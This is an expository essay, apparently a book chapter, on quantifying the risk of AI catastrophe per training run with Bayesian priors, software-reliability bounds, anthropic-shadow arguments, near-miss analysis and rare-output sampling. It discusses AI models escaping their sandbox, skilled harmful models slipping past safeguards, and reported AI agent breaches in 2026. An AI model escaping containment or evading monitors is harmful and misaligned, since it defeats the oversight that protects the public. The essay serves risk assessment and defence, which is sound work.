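There is a weakness in starting from a most likely value and a range, because the analyst still has to choose the shape of the distribution, and the mean can depend on that choice. Kelly and Atwood show how badly this can go. For the loss of outside power, plants did not differ much, and two common shapes gave almost the same mean, 0.09 and 0.10 events a year. They then turned to failure rates for digital control equipment, which varied enormously between sources:

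| Assumed shape for the failure rates | Mean | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamma | 0.09 | 0.011 | 0.43 |
| Lognormal, with narrow limits on the spread | 0.29 | 0.007 | 0.49 |
| Lognormal, with wide limits on the spread | 1.1 | 0.007 | 0.55 |

The mean grew twelvefold while the median barely changed. In the last row, the mean is twice the 95th percentile, so a few imagined sources with huge failure rates account for most of it. Kelly and Atwood suggest that the median may be more representative in such cases. That is fair for describing a typical piece of equipment, but the head of safety still needs the mean for her credence. If the mean depends on a tail that she has no data about, she should say so.

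### Objections to probability of frequency

Some critics object to the word "frequency". Kaplan and Garrick define it by a thought experiment in which we take the proposed action many times and count how often each scenario occurs. Lewis denies that any such number exists. If someone repeated a toss forever, countless different sequences might result, with different frequencies, and no fact settles which of them would. He would use a single-case chance instead. For rare disasters, the thought experiment can also mislead in practice. *On probability in risk analysis of natural disasters* examines the Åknes mountainside in Norway, where up to 100 million cubic metres of rock could slide, and concludes that the frequency interpretation is a fallacy when there are so few data.

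The head of safety avoids much of this by defining θ as a property of the recipe, though she still needs θ to exist.

Kaplan and Garrick also claimed more objectivity than the method can provide. They thought any two rational people with the same evidence must arrive at the same family of curves. The priors for θ above make that hard to believe, and so does the history of the core-melt estimate. Apostolakis and Mosleh (1980), replying to a critic, accepted that people with other opinions of the Reactor Safety Study might get different numbers, and pointed out that Norman Rasmussen, who led the study, had told Congress much the same about their estimate. In 2003, Apostolakis's *How Useful is Quantitative Risk Assessment?* argued that peer review is an essential part of the process and that the numbers complement traditional safety methods.

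Others doubt that a single probability distribution can represent very weak knowledge. Aven and Zio (2011) discuss alternatives, including imprecise probabilities, which replace one number with a range.

For AI, the list of scenarios may be the weakest part. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) reviewed the field in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* after a workshop with 22 experts. They argue that engineers can list in advance most of the ways nuclear and aerospace systems fail, but frontier models have general abilities and work in open-ended settings, so the older methods need substantial adaptation.

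Kaplan and Garrick responded to a similar complaint about the Reactor Safety Study, that a finite list of scenarios must leave something out, by adding a row for everything nobody had thought of. They argued that there is always some evidence about this row, because any scenario that had occurred would already have its own row. The analyst can therefore start with a prior and update on all the years in which nothing unforeseen happened. This works reasonably well for a reactor that changes little from year to year. But a more capable model can fail in ways that no earlier model could, and years of experience with weaker models are poor evidence about those failures.

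### Borrowing evidence from other families

The developer may have only a few runs in the family that matters most. Using those runs alone gives very noisy estimates, while lumping all its runs together hides real differences between families. Partial pooling is a compromise that moves each family's estimate towards the overall average, moving families with few runs the most.

Kelly and Atwood's power-loss data include 29 events at 23 sources over roughly 330 years of operation. Their fitted distribution has a mean of about 0.09 events a year and counts for as much as 23 years of experience. A source's pooled estimate is then (2.1 + events)/(23 + years), where the 2.1 is also a fitted value. Applying this to four of the sources gives:

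| Events | Years | Rate from its own record | Pooled rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.9 | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 21.5 | 0.23 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 12.5 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| 0 | 26.3 | 0 | 0.04 |

The source with one event in about four years has the highest rate of the four on its own record, but not after pooling, because one event in so short a time could easily be bad luck. Five events in 21 years are harder to explain that way. Pooling also gives the source with no events a small positive rate, which is more believable than zero.

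The same idea works for training runs if each family has its own mean and those means come from a common distribution. If the overall mean is m and the common distribution counts for as much as w runs, a family with k events in n runs has a pooled estimate of

(wm + k)/(w + n)

Suppose again that the developer is tracking sandbox escapes, with illustrative values of 2% for m and 50 for w. For the runs with internet access, which had two incidents in eight, the raw rate is 25% and the pooled estimate is 5.2%. For the runs behind the new barriers, which had no incidents in twelve, the raw rate is 0% and the pooled estimate is 1.6%.

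Whether 5.2% is a better estimate than 25% depends on w, which represents how alike the families are. If w were 5, the estimate would be 16%. With 23 power sources, engineers can estimate roughly how much the sources differ. The developer has perhaps three or four families and can hardly estimate how much they differ. This is even harder for catastrophes, because the developer would expect to observe none whether the families are equally safe or their small chances differ a hundredfold. The prior then almost entirely determines the strength of the pooling.

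Pooling misleads most when one family of runs really is different. Internet access, for example, may be what makes an escape possible. In that case, many irrelevant safe runs would pull the estimated chance down despite a real warning. Pooling can also make a developer with poor barriers look safer than it is when it is pooled with careful developers that have good records.

The fifty-first run is at a scale nobody has tried, so its family has no record and its pooled estimate is the overall mean of 2%. This estimate assumes that the new scale is drawn from the same distribution as the old ones. If incidents have become more common as models have grown, the head of safety should model that trend directly. *Bayesian inference in probabilistic risk assessment* notes that the usual models break down when a rate changes over time, so it treats trends separately. A trend fitted to small models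 may still fail at a larger scale, and she can allow for this by giving some credence to the possibility that the new scale is different. If she is 90% sure that it resembles the old ones, and would expect an incident rate of 30% if it doesn't, her estimate is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 30% = 4.8%, with 3 percentage points coming from the possibility that it doesn't.

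## Learning from training runs that ended without a catastrophe

The head of safety's priors so far leave out the developer's fifty clean runs. To include them, she needs the probability of such a record under each possible value of θ, the chance that a run ends in catastrophe. If every run has the same θ and the runs are independent, the probability of n clean runs is (1 − θ)ⁿ. She multiplies her prior for each θ by that figure and rescales the results so they add to 1. High values of θ lose the largest share of their probability because they make a clean record unlikely.

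A beta prior makes this easy, because multiplying its height at each θ by (1 − θ)ⁿ only adds n to b. The posterior is therefore another beta distribution, and the expected chance falls from a/(a + b) to

a / (a + b + n)

For the uniform prior, where a and b are both 1, this is 1/(n + 2), or 1/52 after fifty clean runs. For the log-uniform prior, the expected chance is the ratio of two integrals from one in a million to one:

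∫(1 − θ)⁵⁰ dθ / ∫[(1 − θ)⁵⁰/θ] dθ ≈ 0.0196 / 9.32 ≈ 0.0021

| Prior for θ | Expected chance before any runs | After 50 clean runs | After 500 clean runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 50% | 1.9% | 0.20% |
| Jeffreys | 50% | 0.98% | 0.10% |
| Log-uniform, from one in a million to one | 7.2% | 0.21% | 0.028% |
| 90% on zero, the rest log-uniform | 0.72% | 0.015% | 0.0015% |

All four figures fall steeply, but they don't converge. The highest is about 70 times the lowest before the first run and about 130 times the lowest after fifty. Clean runs can rule out large values of θ, but these priors differ mainly in the probability they assign to small ones.

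In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) apply the uniform-prior formula to software development methods. If a method has succeeded n times out of n, someone who began in ignorance should have a credence of (n + 1)/(n + 2) that it will succeed next time. They think even this is probably optimistic, because a new product is seldom similar enough to the old ones.

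### The rule of three

She might prefer a figure that needs no prior. Classical statistics provides an upper bound, which she finds by asking how large θ would have to be for fifty clean runs to have only a 5% chance:

(1 − θ)⁵⁰ = 0.05, so θ = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 0.058

The 95% upper bound is therefore 5.8%. When θ is small, (1 − θ)ⁿ is close to e⁻ⁿᶿ, and e⁻³ is about 0.05, so the bound is roughly 3/n. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. For fifty runs it gives 6%.

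The 95% describes how often the method works, so she needs a prior to turn it into a credence that θ is below 5.8%. She would be about 95% sure of this with the uniform prior, and more than 99.9% sure with the prior that puts 90% on zero.

The rule also shows how slowly this evidence builds up. To bring the bound down to 1 in 1,000, the developer would need about 3,000 clean runs, which would take 150 years at twenty runs a year. Bringing it below 1 in 1,000,000 would take about three million clean runs, or 150,000 years.

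### What software engineers found

Aviation engineers ran into this problem decades ago. The requirement that Littlewood and Strigini quote most prominently is for fewer than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours of flight. They consider a program that has run for t₀ hours without failing, and a tester who started out with no useful beliefs about its failure rate. The tester's credence that it will run for at least another t hours should be

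t₀ / (t + t₀)

so there is an even chance that it will last as long again as it already has. To expect a billion hours on that basis, the tester would have to watch it for a billion hours, which is over 100,000 years. Strong prior beliefs shorten the wait, but then the beliefs do most of the work. Someone who tests for a thousand hours and wants an even chance of a million more has to believe in the million almost from the start.

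In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli reach similar figures for a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. Testers could expect to wait 1.14 million years for the first failure if they ran one copy, or 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies at once.

They also examine a more hopeful approach, in which testers fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In one experiment, a program's failure rate fell from 98% per input after the first fix to less than 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the aviation standard after 23 fixes, but just finding the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years.

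Butler and Finelli find one favourable case, in which a system receives an input only once a month and testers can check each input in a tenth of a second. Sixteen days of testing could then be enough. Training runs are also infrequent, but a full-scale test of one takes as long as the run itself.

These results are less discouraging for a board that tolerates a 1% chance per run, since about 300 clean and comparable runs would bring the upper bound down to that level. For stricter targets, Littlewood and Strigini suggest designing the surrounding system to depend less on the software. They cite British nuclear guidelines that forbid assuming safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands, however good it seems.

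### The danger that a clean record leaves

The head of safety gets a much lower figure with her three-hypothesis prior than with most of the all-purpose priors. All the numbers are still illustrative.

| Possible θ | Credence before | Chance of 50 clean runs | Credence after | Contribution to her credence in catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 90% | 99.995% | 91.3% | 0.0001% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% | 95.1% | 8.7% | 0.0087% |
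| 1 in 10 | 1% | 0.5% | 0.005% | 0.0005% |
| **All** | **100%** | | **100%** | **about 0.0093%** |

Her credence in a catastrophe on the next run falls from 0.109% to about 0.0093%, a factor of almost twelve. Nearly all of the fall comes from the worst hypothesis, which had supplied nine-tenths of the total. The 1-in-1,000 hypothesis now supplies that share, and a short record of clean runs has little effect on it. Even after 1,000 clean runs, her credence would be about 0.0036%.

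But the 0.0093% depends on her arbitrary choice to put her last 1% of credence on a chance of 1 in 10, which fifty clean runs are strong evidence against. Suppose she will say only that she is 90% sure θ is at most one in a million and 99% sure it is at most 1 in 1,000. Many priors fit these beliefs. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) describes a method for such cases called conservative Bayesian inference. It updates every prior that fits the stated beliefs and reports the worst result.

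For her two statements, the worst prior puts the last 1% of credence on a θ of about 2%, which is dangerous but would still produce fifty clean runs more than a third of the time. With this prior, her credence in a catastrophe is about 0.016%, nearly twice the figure from her table. The worst prior changes with the evidence, and after 500 clean runs it would put the last 1% on a θ of about 0.2%.

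The method can also set a floor on her confidence that θ is small. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), an assessor starts with some confidence c that the chance of failure is at most ε, and wants to know how confident to be that it is at most a larger number b. For independent runs, the worst prior puts c exactly at ε and everything else just above b. After n clean runs her confidence is therefore at least

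c(1 − ε)ⁿ / [c(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − c)(1 − b)ⁿ]

If someone starts 90% sure that θ, the chance of catastrophe per run, is at most one in a million, 50 runs without a catastrophe make them at least 90.4% sure that it is at most one in a thousand. After 3,000 such runs, they could be at least 99.4% sure.

It is also doubtful that the runs are independent. Suppose one shared piece of code determined all fifty outcomes, and the next run will use new code. The record then counts as only one trial without a catastrophe, and the uniform prior gives the next run a 1/3 chance of catastrophe instead of 1/52. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) extends the conservative method to such cases by letting assessors state how confident they are that the tests are independent, then finding the worst prior consistent with what they state.

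### When the next run is different

The fifty-first run will be larger than any before it. Littlewood and Strigini distinguish two possible errors in forecasting from past products. The sample may be too small to represent its population, and the new product may not belong to that population. More data reduces only the first error. To assess the second, engineers would need a convincing measure of how similar two software projects are, and Littlewood and Strigini say none exists.

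The head of safety can allow for this with a credence of her own. Suppose she thinks there is a 20% chance that the next run is so different that the record is irrelevant. In that case she goes back to her original 0.109%:

0.8 × 0.0093% + 0.2 × 0.109% ≈ 0.029%

Her credence in a catastrophe has tripled, and three-quarters of it now comes from the possibility that the record doesn't apply. Even an endless series of further clean runs of the old kind could not bring it below about 0.022% unless she also became more confident that the next run resembles the earlier ones. Going back to the original prior may also be too optimistic, since a more capable model could justify a higher prior than the earlier ones did.

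Partial pooling avoids an all-or-nothing choice between relevance and irrelevance. Suppose each family of similar runs has its own θ, drawn from a beta distribution with mean μ and concentration κ, and she is certain that μ is 1%. After fifty clean runs in one family, the expected chance for that family is

μκ / (κ + 50)

If κ is 10, this is about 0.17%, because the families differ widely and she can conclude that this one is probably among the safe ones. If κ is 1,000, it is 0.95%, because every family has a chance close to 1% and the clean record was probably luck. In both cases the expected chance for a new family stays at 1%, because she was already certain of μ, the average across families.

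If she is unsure of μ, she can learn something about a new family from the record. With her earlier credences of 0.9 that μ is 0.01% and 0.1 that it is 1%, and κ at 10, the expected chance for a new family is 0.109% before any runs. Fifty clean runs in a single family lower it to about 0.094%. One clean run in each of fifty families would lower it to about 0.073%, because fifty clean runs in a single family might only mean that the family is unusually safe. A developer that has repeated much the same recipe fifty times has therefore learned less about a new recipe than it would have from fifty different ones.

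### Harm that has not appeared yet

Some of the fifty runs are clean so far but still inside their three-year window. If d is the share of catastrophes that would have shown by now, the chance that a run looks clean today is 1 − dθ, and the chance that all fifty do is (1 − dθ)⁵⁰. When d is one half, the same record is compatible with a θ about twice as high. The uniform prior then gives about 3.8% instead of 1.9%, and her three-hypothesis table gives about 0.017% instead of 0.0093%.

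She can do better by giving each run its own d. Suppose twenty runs are over three years old, so that any catastrophe would have shown. Another twenty are at the stage where half would have shown, and for the last ten only a tenth would have. As long as θ is small, the record is worth about

20 × 1 + 20 × 0.5 + 10 × 0.1 = 31

complete clean runs, and the uniform prior gives about 3%. The ten newest runs together count for only one.

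The values of d are hard to estimate because nobody has seen how long a catastrophe of this kind takes to appear. If she bases her estimates on lesser faults that appeared quickly, she will overestimate how much evidence the record provides, because slower faults may not have appeared yet. Waiting raises d for every run already in the record, which adds evidence without the danger of new runs.

### Survivors and the anthropic shadow

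If a catastrophe would leave nobody to record it, a clean record can seem worthless as evidence about its chance.

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, develop this thought for natural disasters such as the eruption of a supervolcano. Let P be the chance of an eruption in a given period and Q the chance that humanity survives one. Given that humanity is still here, the probability that an eruption occurred is

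PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

If the true chance P of a disaster is 0.5 and the chance Q that we would survive it is 0.1, the chance estimated from our history is 0.05/0.55, or about 9%. The true chance is 5.5 times higher. This factor grows without limit as Q approaches zero, and Ćirković and colleagues conclude that we should have no confidence in estimates from history for events that would certainly wipe us out. They call the range of disasters hidden from us this way the anthropic shadow.

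Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts the arithmetic but argues that it answers the wrong question. It gives the eruptions that survivors should expect to find if they already know P. They actually know what they found and want to estimate P. The chance of k eruptions in n periods, none of them fatal, is proportional to

Pᵏ(1 − P)ⁿ⁻ᵏ × Qᵏ

The factor Qᵏ is the same for every value of P, so it cancels when the survivors rescale their credences. They should estimate P exactly as they would estimate the bias of a coin.

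The shadow argument leaves out what survival shows about P. With Q at 0.1, the chance of surviving fifty periods is about one in ten trillion if P is 0.5, and about 1.4% if P is 1/11. So hardly anyone would survive in a very dangerous world, though those who did would see fewer eruptions than they should expect. Thomas regards forgetting this as a form of base-rate neglect, as when someone judges a medical test without considering how common the disease is. In *Against Anthropic Shadow*, Toby Crisford had also doubted the effect, though he allowed that he might be missing something.

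Thomas tests the intuition that survivors are in a special position by imagining Jill, a Martian whose existence does not depend on what happens on Earth. She studies Earth's history and learns everything that Jack, an Earthling, knows about it. Unlike Jack, she could have discovered a fatal eruption, but they have the same evidence about P. So if Jill should conclude that eruptions are rare, Jack should too.

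Survivorship bias is still a danger when somebody chooses a case because it survived. Thomas's example is a researcher who seeks out ten people aged 100 on a Mediterranean diet and notes that none has had a fatal heart attack. This is no evidence for the diet, because he would have found such people whether or not the diet prevents fatal heart attacks. The same observation would be good evidence if he had picked the ten at random when they were young.

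Suppose 1,000 developers each attempt fifty training runs, the chance θ that a run causes a catastrophe is 1 in 10, and a catastrophe closes the developer that causes it. About five developers should finish with a clean record. An investor who searches for a developer with fifty clean runs will almost certainly find one, so finding it shows very little about θ. If the investor had instead chosen one developer before its first run and then seen fifty clean runs, that would be strong evidence that θ is lower than 1 in 10. An industry database that includes only companies still in business has the same fault as the search, because it leaves out the developers that closed after a catastrophe.

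People still disagree about how to reason about their own place in history. According to the Doomsday Argument, you should regard yourself as a typical member of everyone who will ever live, so finding that you come early should make you expect fewer people after you. Someone who reasons this way cannot simply set their credence in an outcome equal to its known chance when the outcome affects how many people there will be. Thomas (2021), in *Doomsday and Objective Chance*, avoids this problem with a version of the Principal Principle designed for people who know who they are and what time it is. Their credences should match the known chances as usual, so they have no extra reason to expect an early doomsday.

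In a forum discussion that Rose (2024) opened with *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, a commenter named Trammell supposed that the yearly chance of extinction was equally likely to be 1/2 or 1/10, in a world that could last two years at most. After one year of survival, the credence in the 1/2 chance should fall to 5/14, or about 36%, under ordinary conditionalization and under both of the leading rules for reasoning about one's place among observers. Lukas Finnveden pointed out that with two planets, one of those two rules gives 38.5%. Trammell attributed the difference to doomsday reasoning, and Finnveden found that explanation persuasive.

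The dispute has little practical effect for the head of safety, because a catastrophe that kills a thousand people leaves almost everyone alive to record it. Even for an event with a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening, and a 10% chance of wiping out humanity if it did, the formula from Ćirković and colleagues would raise her estimate by only about a ninth.

### Near misses and the incidents of 2026

If no catastrophe has occurred, she can study events that might have led to one. In precursor analysis, engineers estimate the chance that each recorded near miss would have ended in disaster, given the barriers still in place. They add up these chances and divide by the number of trials to estimate the chance of disaster per trial.

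In the fictional developer's record, a model reached a computer outside its sandbox in two of the fifty runs. Suppose her engineers think that one escape had a 1 in 500 chance of leading to a catastrophe and the other 1 in 2,000. Adding these chances gives 0.0025 for the fifty runs, or an average of 0.005% per run. This estimate covers only catastrophes that begin with an escape her monitors would detect, and it still depends on the engineers' judgement of the two chances.

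A contained escape is good news about the barrier that stopped it and bad news about the ones that didn't. To see which matters more, suppose she starts with separate uniform priors for the chance of an escape and for the chance that an escape becomes a catastrophe. After n runs with k escapes, all contained, her expected chance of a catastrophe by this route is

(k + 1)/(n + 2) × 1/(k + 2)

Her estimate is 0.96% after fifty runs with no escapes, 1.4% if two escapes were contained, and 1.8% if ten were. Under these priors, contained escapes raise the estimate but can't double it, because each one also makes the last barrier look more reliable.

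Outside the fictional case, developers now have many near misses to consider. According to the Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, AI agents from four leading companies breached hundreds of corporate and government systems in 2026. Some of that year's incidents happened while developers were training or testing their models.

Incidents like these are strong evidence that certain things are possible. If the head of safety had put 90% of her credence on θ being zero because she thought a model in training could not reach outside systems, she would have to reconsider. Cutting that 90% to 50% would raise her figure after fifty clean runs from 0.015% to about 0.085%.

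Reported incidents are much weaker evidence about rates. Calculating a rate requires knowing how many runs and tests had no incident, and how many incidents went undetected or unreported. Testers may also try to provoke dangerous behaviour, sometimes with safeguards switched off, so a rate from testing may not apply to training.

The breaches also don't show how often a breach would lead to mass harm. If 300 independent breaches had all ended without a catastrophe, the rule of three would put the chance of catastrophe per breach below about 1%. But a single group of agents can break into many systems in one incident, and those breaches would count as closer to one trial. Most of the breaches may also have had no plausible way of causing a thousand deaths.

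She could lower the threshold to try to find more cases. Stephen Casper, a computer scientist interviewed in the Harvard Gazette, helped write a study of AI-enabled terrorism that counts an attack as major if it causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage. He says there have been no major incidents involving biological or chemical weapons so far, so even this lower threshold yields no cases of those kinds. He still thinks the trends point to credible risks within a year or two, if not already.

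An incident also changes the process the head of safety is trying to measure, because developers respond by adding barriers. Littlewood and Strigini warn that there is no limit to how much less reliable a bad fix can make safety-critical software, and that running the software for a long time without a failure seems to be the only way to gain confidence in a fix. If she counts only the runs since the new barriers were added, she has twelve clean runs instead of fifty, and the uniform prior gives 1/14, or about 7%.

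## Estimating the parts of the chance that can be measured

The head of safety can learn little about a new set-up from past runs, but her engineers can test parts of it without risking a catastrophe. They can plant a mock attack to see whether the monitors catch it, or ask a model the same dangerous question thousands of times. To use the results, she has to split the catastrophe into steps and work out how each one depends on the steps before it.

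One route to catastrophe begins when training produces a model with a harmful disposition, meaning a tendency to do serious harm in some circumstances, even if they have not yet arisen.

| Step | Probability, given all the earlier steps |
|---|---|
| Training produces a model with a harmful disposition | 5% |
| The model acts on it within the three-year window | 20% |
| The safeguards fail to stop it | 9.8% |
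| The harm grows to the catastrophic threshold | 8.2% |

By the definition of conditional probability, the chance that all four happen is the product:

0.05 × 0.20 × 0.098 × 0.082 ≈ 0.00008

or 0.008%. The multiplication is valid only if each figure really is conditional on the earlier steps, and the last two figures are easy to get wrong. Suppose that nine in ten harmful models would be clumsy and one in ten skilled, and that both kinds are equally likely to act.

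| Kind of harmful model | Share | Safeguards miss it | Harm would grow to a catastrophe if nothing stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clumsy | 90% | 2% | 0.1% |
| Skilled | 10% | 80% | 10% |
| **Average** | | **9.8%** | **1.1%** |

An engineer who tests the safeguards and the growth of harm separately, on a typical mixture of harmful models, will get an average rate for each step. Multiplying these rates as though the steps were independent gives about 0.0011% for the whole route, which is seven and a half times too low. About 82% of the models that get past the safeguards are skilled, a higher share than in the typical mixture. Harm from the models that get past grows to a catastrophe 8.2% of the time, so the calculation should use that rate for the second step.

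Multiplying the averages will instead overstate the danger if the models that act most readily are also the easiest to catch.

The head of safety needs a similar chain for every other route, such as criminals using the finished model. If her list of routes is complete, the sum of their probabilities is at least the total chance of catastrophe, however the routes depend on each other.

### From scenarios to linked steps

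In December 2025, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI published a procedure for building such chains, which they developed by working on cyberattacks. They start by combining types of attacker, target and method. Their example lists give 560 combinations, so they choose a few representative scenarios based on history and plausibility. They then estimate the harm from each scenario with and without AI.

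Suppose, for illustration, that 100 criminal groups each make five attempts a year at a certain attack, that 0.4% of attempts succeed, and that each success costs $2 million. The expected cost is

100 × 5 × 0.004 × $2 million = $4 million a year

If an AI model doubles the number of attempts and raises the success rate to 1%, the cost rises fivefold to $20 million, even though neither change is dramatic on its own.

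Some of the inputs to this calculation can be measured. Incident reports and crime statistics help set the figures for attacks without AI, and benchmarks (standard sets of tasks) show what a model can do. But no benchmark measures how much a model that solves a given coding task would help a criminal gang. To estimate this, Murray and colleagues ask experts to suppose that a model can solve every task up to a certain difficulty more than 90% of the time, and to estimate the probability of one step in the attack. They repeat the question for about five levels of difficulty and join the answers into a curve. Anyone can then use the curve to convert a new model's score into a probability, though the curve itself is still expert judgement.

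To combine the steps, a computer draws all the inputs for each trial from the same expert. This avoids a problem in Bates's simulations of AI risk, which picked a person at random separately for each step. Suppose that one expert gives two steps a probability of 50% each and another gives them 1% each. If each expert's answers stay together, the average of the two products is 12.5%. If the simulation draws the answer for each step separately, the average falls to 6.5%, because it often pairs one expert's high answer with the other's low one.

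Murray and colleagues also do not model the link between the number of attackers and their success rate, although more criminals would presumably attempt an attack that had become easier. For simplicity, they give no probability to paths they left out. They warn that their ranges describe uncertainty about an average, so the method probably underestimates the total when a few enormous losses dominate. They recommend modelling such extreme losses, which include catastrophes, separately.

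The procedure helps the head of safety more with criminal misuse than with the first step in her own chain. People committed cybercrime before AI existed, so she can start from its past rate, but Murray and colleagues acknowledge that there is no such rate for a model escaping its developer's control.

### Putting a price on imagined disasters

A method based on past attacks will tend to miss new kinds. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) address this in *Dark Speculation* by dividing possible disasters into those people have observed, those they have only imagined, and those nobody has imagined. They aim to move disasters from the third group into the second.

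Carpenter and colleagues base their proposal on an exercise that the US government already sets for insurers under its terrorism insurance programme. One year the government described a car bomb spreading radioactive material from a named street corner in Atlanta, specified the time of day and the wind direction, and asked each company to estimate its losses. Under the proposal, one team would write similarly detailed stories of AI catastrophes. Underwriters, the specialists who price insurance, would estimate how often each would happen and how much it would cost. The organisers would add the results to the estimates for disasters that have happened, publish the total and start on another story.

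If λ is a scenario's expected frequency per year and ξ its average loss, it contributes λξ to the expected yearly loss. An analyst who does no organised speculation might still think of the scenario, with probability π, and so on average will understate the loss by

(1 − π) × λξ

A $10 billion disaster expected once in 1,000 years has an expected loss, λξ, of $10 million a year. If the analyst has a 30% chance of thinking of it, the estimate will be too low by an average of $7 million a year.

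Carpenter and colleagues want the writers and the underwriters to work independently. This seems wise, since someone who has spent a week making a disaster vivid may find it too easy to believe. Each added detail also makes a story less probable, and the probability of a bomb on a particular corner at a particular hour is practically zero. The underwriters therefore have to treat the story as representing a class of similar events, which brings back the reference-class problem. They also never find out what the imagined disaster would have cost. Carpenter and colleagues allow for errors in the loss estimates but assume that these average out to zero, and more rounds would not remove an error if every underwriter made it.

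The two methods suit different parts of her problem. SaferAI's method breaks a familiar kind of attack into steps that experts can estimate one at a time, while *Dark Speculation* gives her more scenarios but estimates each one as a whole. She could use the stories to add routes to her list, then divide the most worrying ones into steps. Her list would still omit unimagined disasters, and Carpenter and colleagues worry that an analyst who has speculated diligently may become overconfident and forget them.

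For this reason, participants at the expert workshop that Jackson and colleagues report thought many current methods may produce only lower bounds on risk. A lower bound can help a developer choose between two safeguards, but a board needs an upper bound to judge whether a run is safe enough.

Jackson and colleagues also find that most current risk models assume their inputs are independent and rarely justify it. A risk model with five inputs has ten pairs that might be related, and one with ten inputs has 45. AI abilities tend to improve together, so an AI model that is good at writing malicious software is probably good at hiding it too, like the skilled models in the example above. But each relationship has to be estimated, usually with little data, and the extra guesses may do more harm than the assumption they replace. Splitting a scenario into finer steps also adds guesses, which can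 make the result look precise while leaving it sensitive to small changes in poorly supported figures.

No one can check the final answer either, because there are no AI catastrophes to compare these models with, whereas insurers can compare a flood model with records of floods. Jackson and colleagues suggest testing single links instead, for example with controlled trials that measure how much an AI model improves novice hackers' performance. They would also build several models on different assumptions and see where their answers differ. The head of safety could do the same with her chain, and she would find that the 5% in the first row matters as much as any other figure and has the least evidence behind it.

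### Measuring very rare outputs

Engineers can measure the second step much better, at least for a model that already exists. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) ask how likely a given model is to produce a certain kind of output, given a precise description of its inputs, when that probability is too small to estimate by sampling. If the probability is far below 1/n, n samples will almost always contain no examples, so the tester can't tell one in ten billion from one in a hundred billion billion. Wu and Hilton note that others had considered the problem earlier in computer vision.

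Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, show how much a small sample can miss. They gave five openly available models 313 harmful requests, without wording meant to trick the models into complying. When Meta's small model Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, choosing the most likely next word at every step, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. When they drew 10,000 varied answers to each request, at least one answer was harmful for 74.0% of the requests. For Microsoft's Phi-4, the share rose from 1.0% to 27.1%.

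The 74.0% is the share of requests that produced at least one harmful answer, so the share of answers that were harmful could still be tiny. The figure also depends on the software that judged the answers. If the judge wrongly labeled just one in 10,000 harmless answers as harmful, it would flag at least one answer for about 63% of requests even if the model never gave a harmful answer. Anyone who measures events this rare needs to know the judge's error rate at least as precisely as the rate of the events.

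To estimate the probability of a harmful answer to within about 10% by plain sampling, a tester needs to see roughly 100 harmful answers. If the true rate is one in 10,000, that takes about a million samples. Importance sampling needs fewer samples because it draws answers from a different source that produces harmful answers more often, and then corrects for the difference.

Let p(x) be the probability that the original model gives answer x to a request, and q(x) the probability that the other source gives it. Let h(x) be 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't. The probability of a harmful answer from the original model is

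P = Σ p(x)h(x) = Σ q(x) × [p(x)/q(x)] × h(x)

where the sum covers every possible answer. The second form only multiplies and divides by q(x), but it is an average over answers from the other source. The tester can therefore draw k answers from that source and calculate

estimate of P = (1/k) × Σ [p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)] × h(xᵢ)

Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 times, the other source gives one once in ten, and each harmful answer is 1,000 times more likely to come from the other source than from the original model. Among 500 answers from the other source, the tester can expect about 50 harmful ones. Each has a weight of 1/1,000, so the estimate is 50 × 0.001 / 500 = 0.0001, which matches the original model's rate. If the tester instead drew 500 answers from the original model, there would be a 95% chance of seeing no harmful ones.

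The other source must be able to produce every harmful answer that the original model can. If it rarely produces some of them, the estimate is still right on average, but it will usually be too low, and occasionally one answer with a huge weight will make it far too high. In practice the weights vary considerably. Angell and colleagues used altered copies of each model as the other source and matched the results of plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, well short of the thousandfold saving in the idealized example.

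Importance sampling also works only if someone can find examples of the bad behaviour. A model might misbehave only when it sees a particular string of characters, and sampling may never produce that string. Wu and Hilton therefore tried a second approach, which fits a curve to the numbers inside the model and extends it to values too extreme to have appeared in the samples. In one version, they split a model's internal state into two parts, treated these as independent, and paired each sample of one part with each sample of the other, so that about 65,000 samples gave over four billion combinations.

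They tested both approaches on very small models and harmless outputs, with true probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Importance sampling did better than the second approach, and both did better than plain sampling. They are still interested in the second approach because it doesn't need an actual example, though it relies on another assumption of independence.

### From a test to a million queries

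A rare output matters more when many people use the model. If each query has a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, and the queries are independent, a million queries will produce one harmful answer on average. The chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000 ≈ 1 − 1/e ≈ 0.63

or 63%. A footnote in Angell and colleagues' paper approximates this chance by the expected number, which would make it 100%. The approximation is good only when the expected number is well below one. Two million queries would raise the chance to 86%, and ten million to 99.995%.

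Much else has to happen before a harmful answer leads to a catastrophe. At a billion queries a day and one harmful answer per million, the model would give about 1.1 million harmful answers in the three-year window. To keep the expected number of resulting catastrophes below 1 in 1,000, each harmful answer would need less than about a one-in-a-billion chance of leading to one. Nobody can measure that chance directly, so estimating the risk of catastrophe requires a judgement about the later steps, even with an excellent estimate of the rate of harmful answers.

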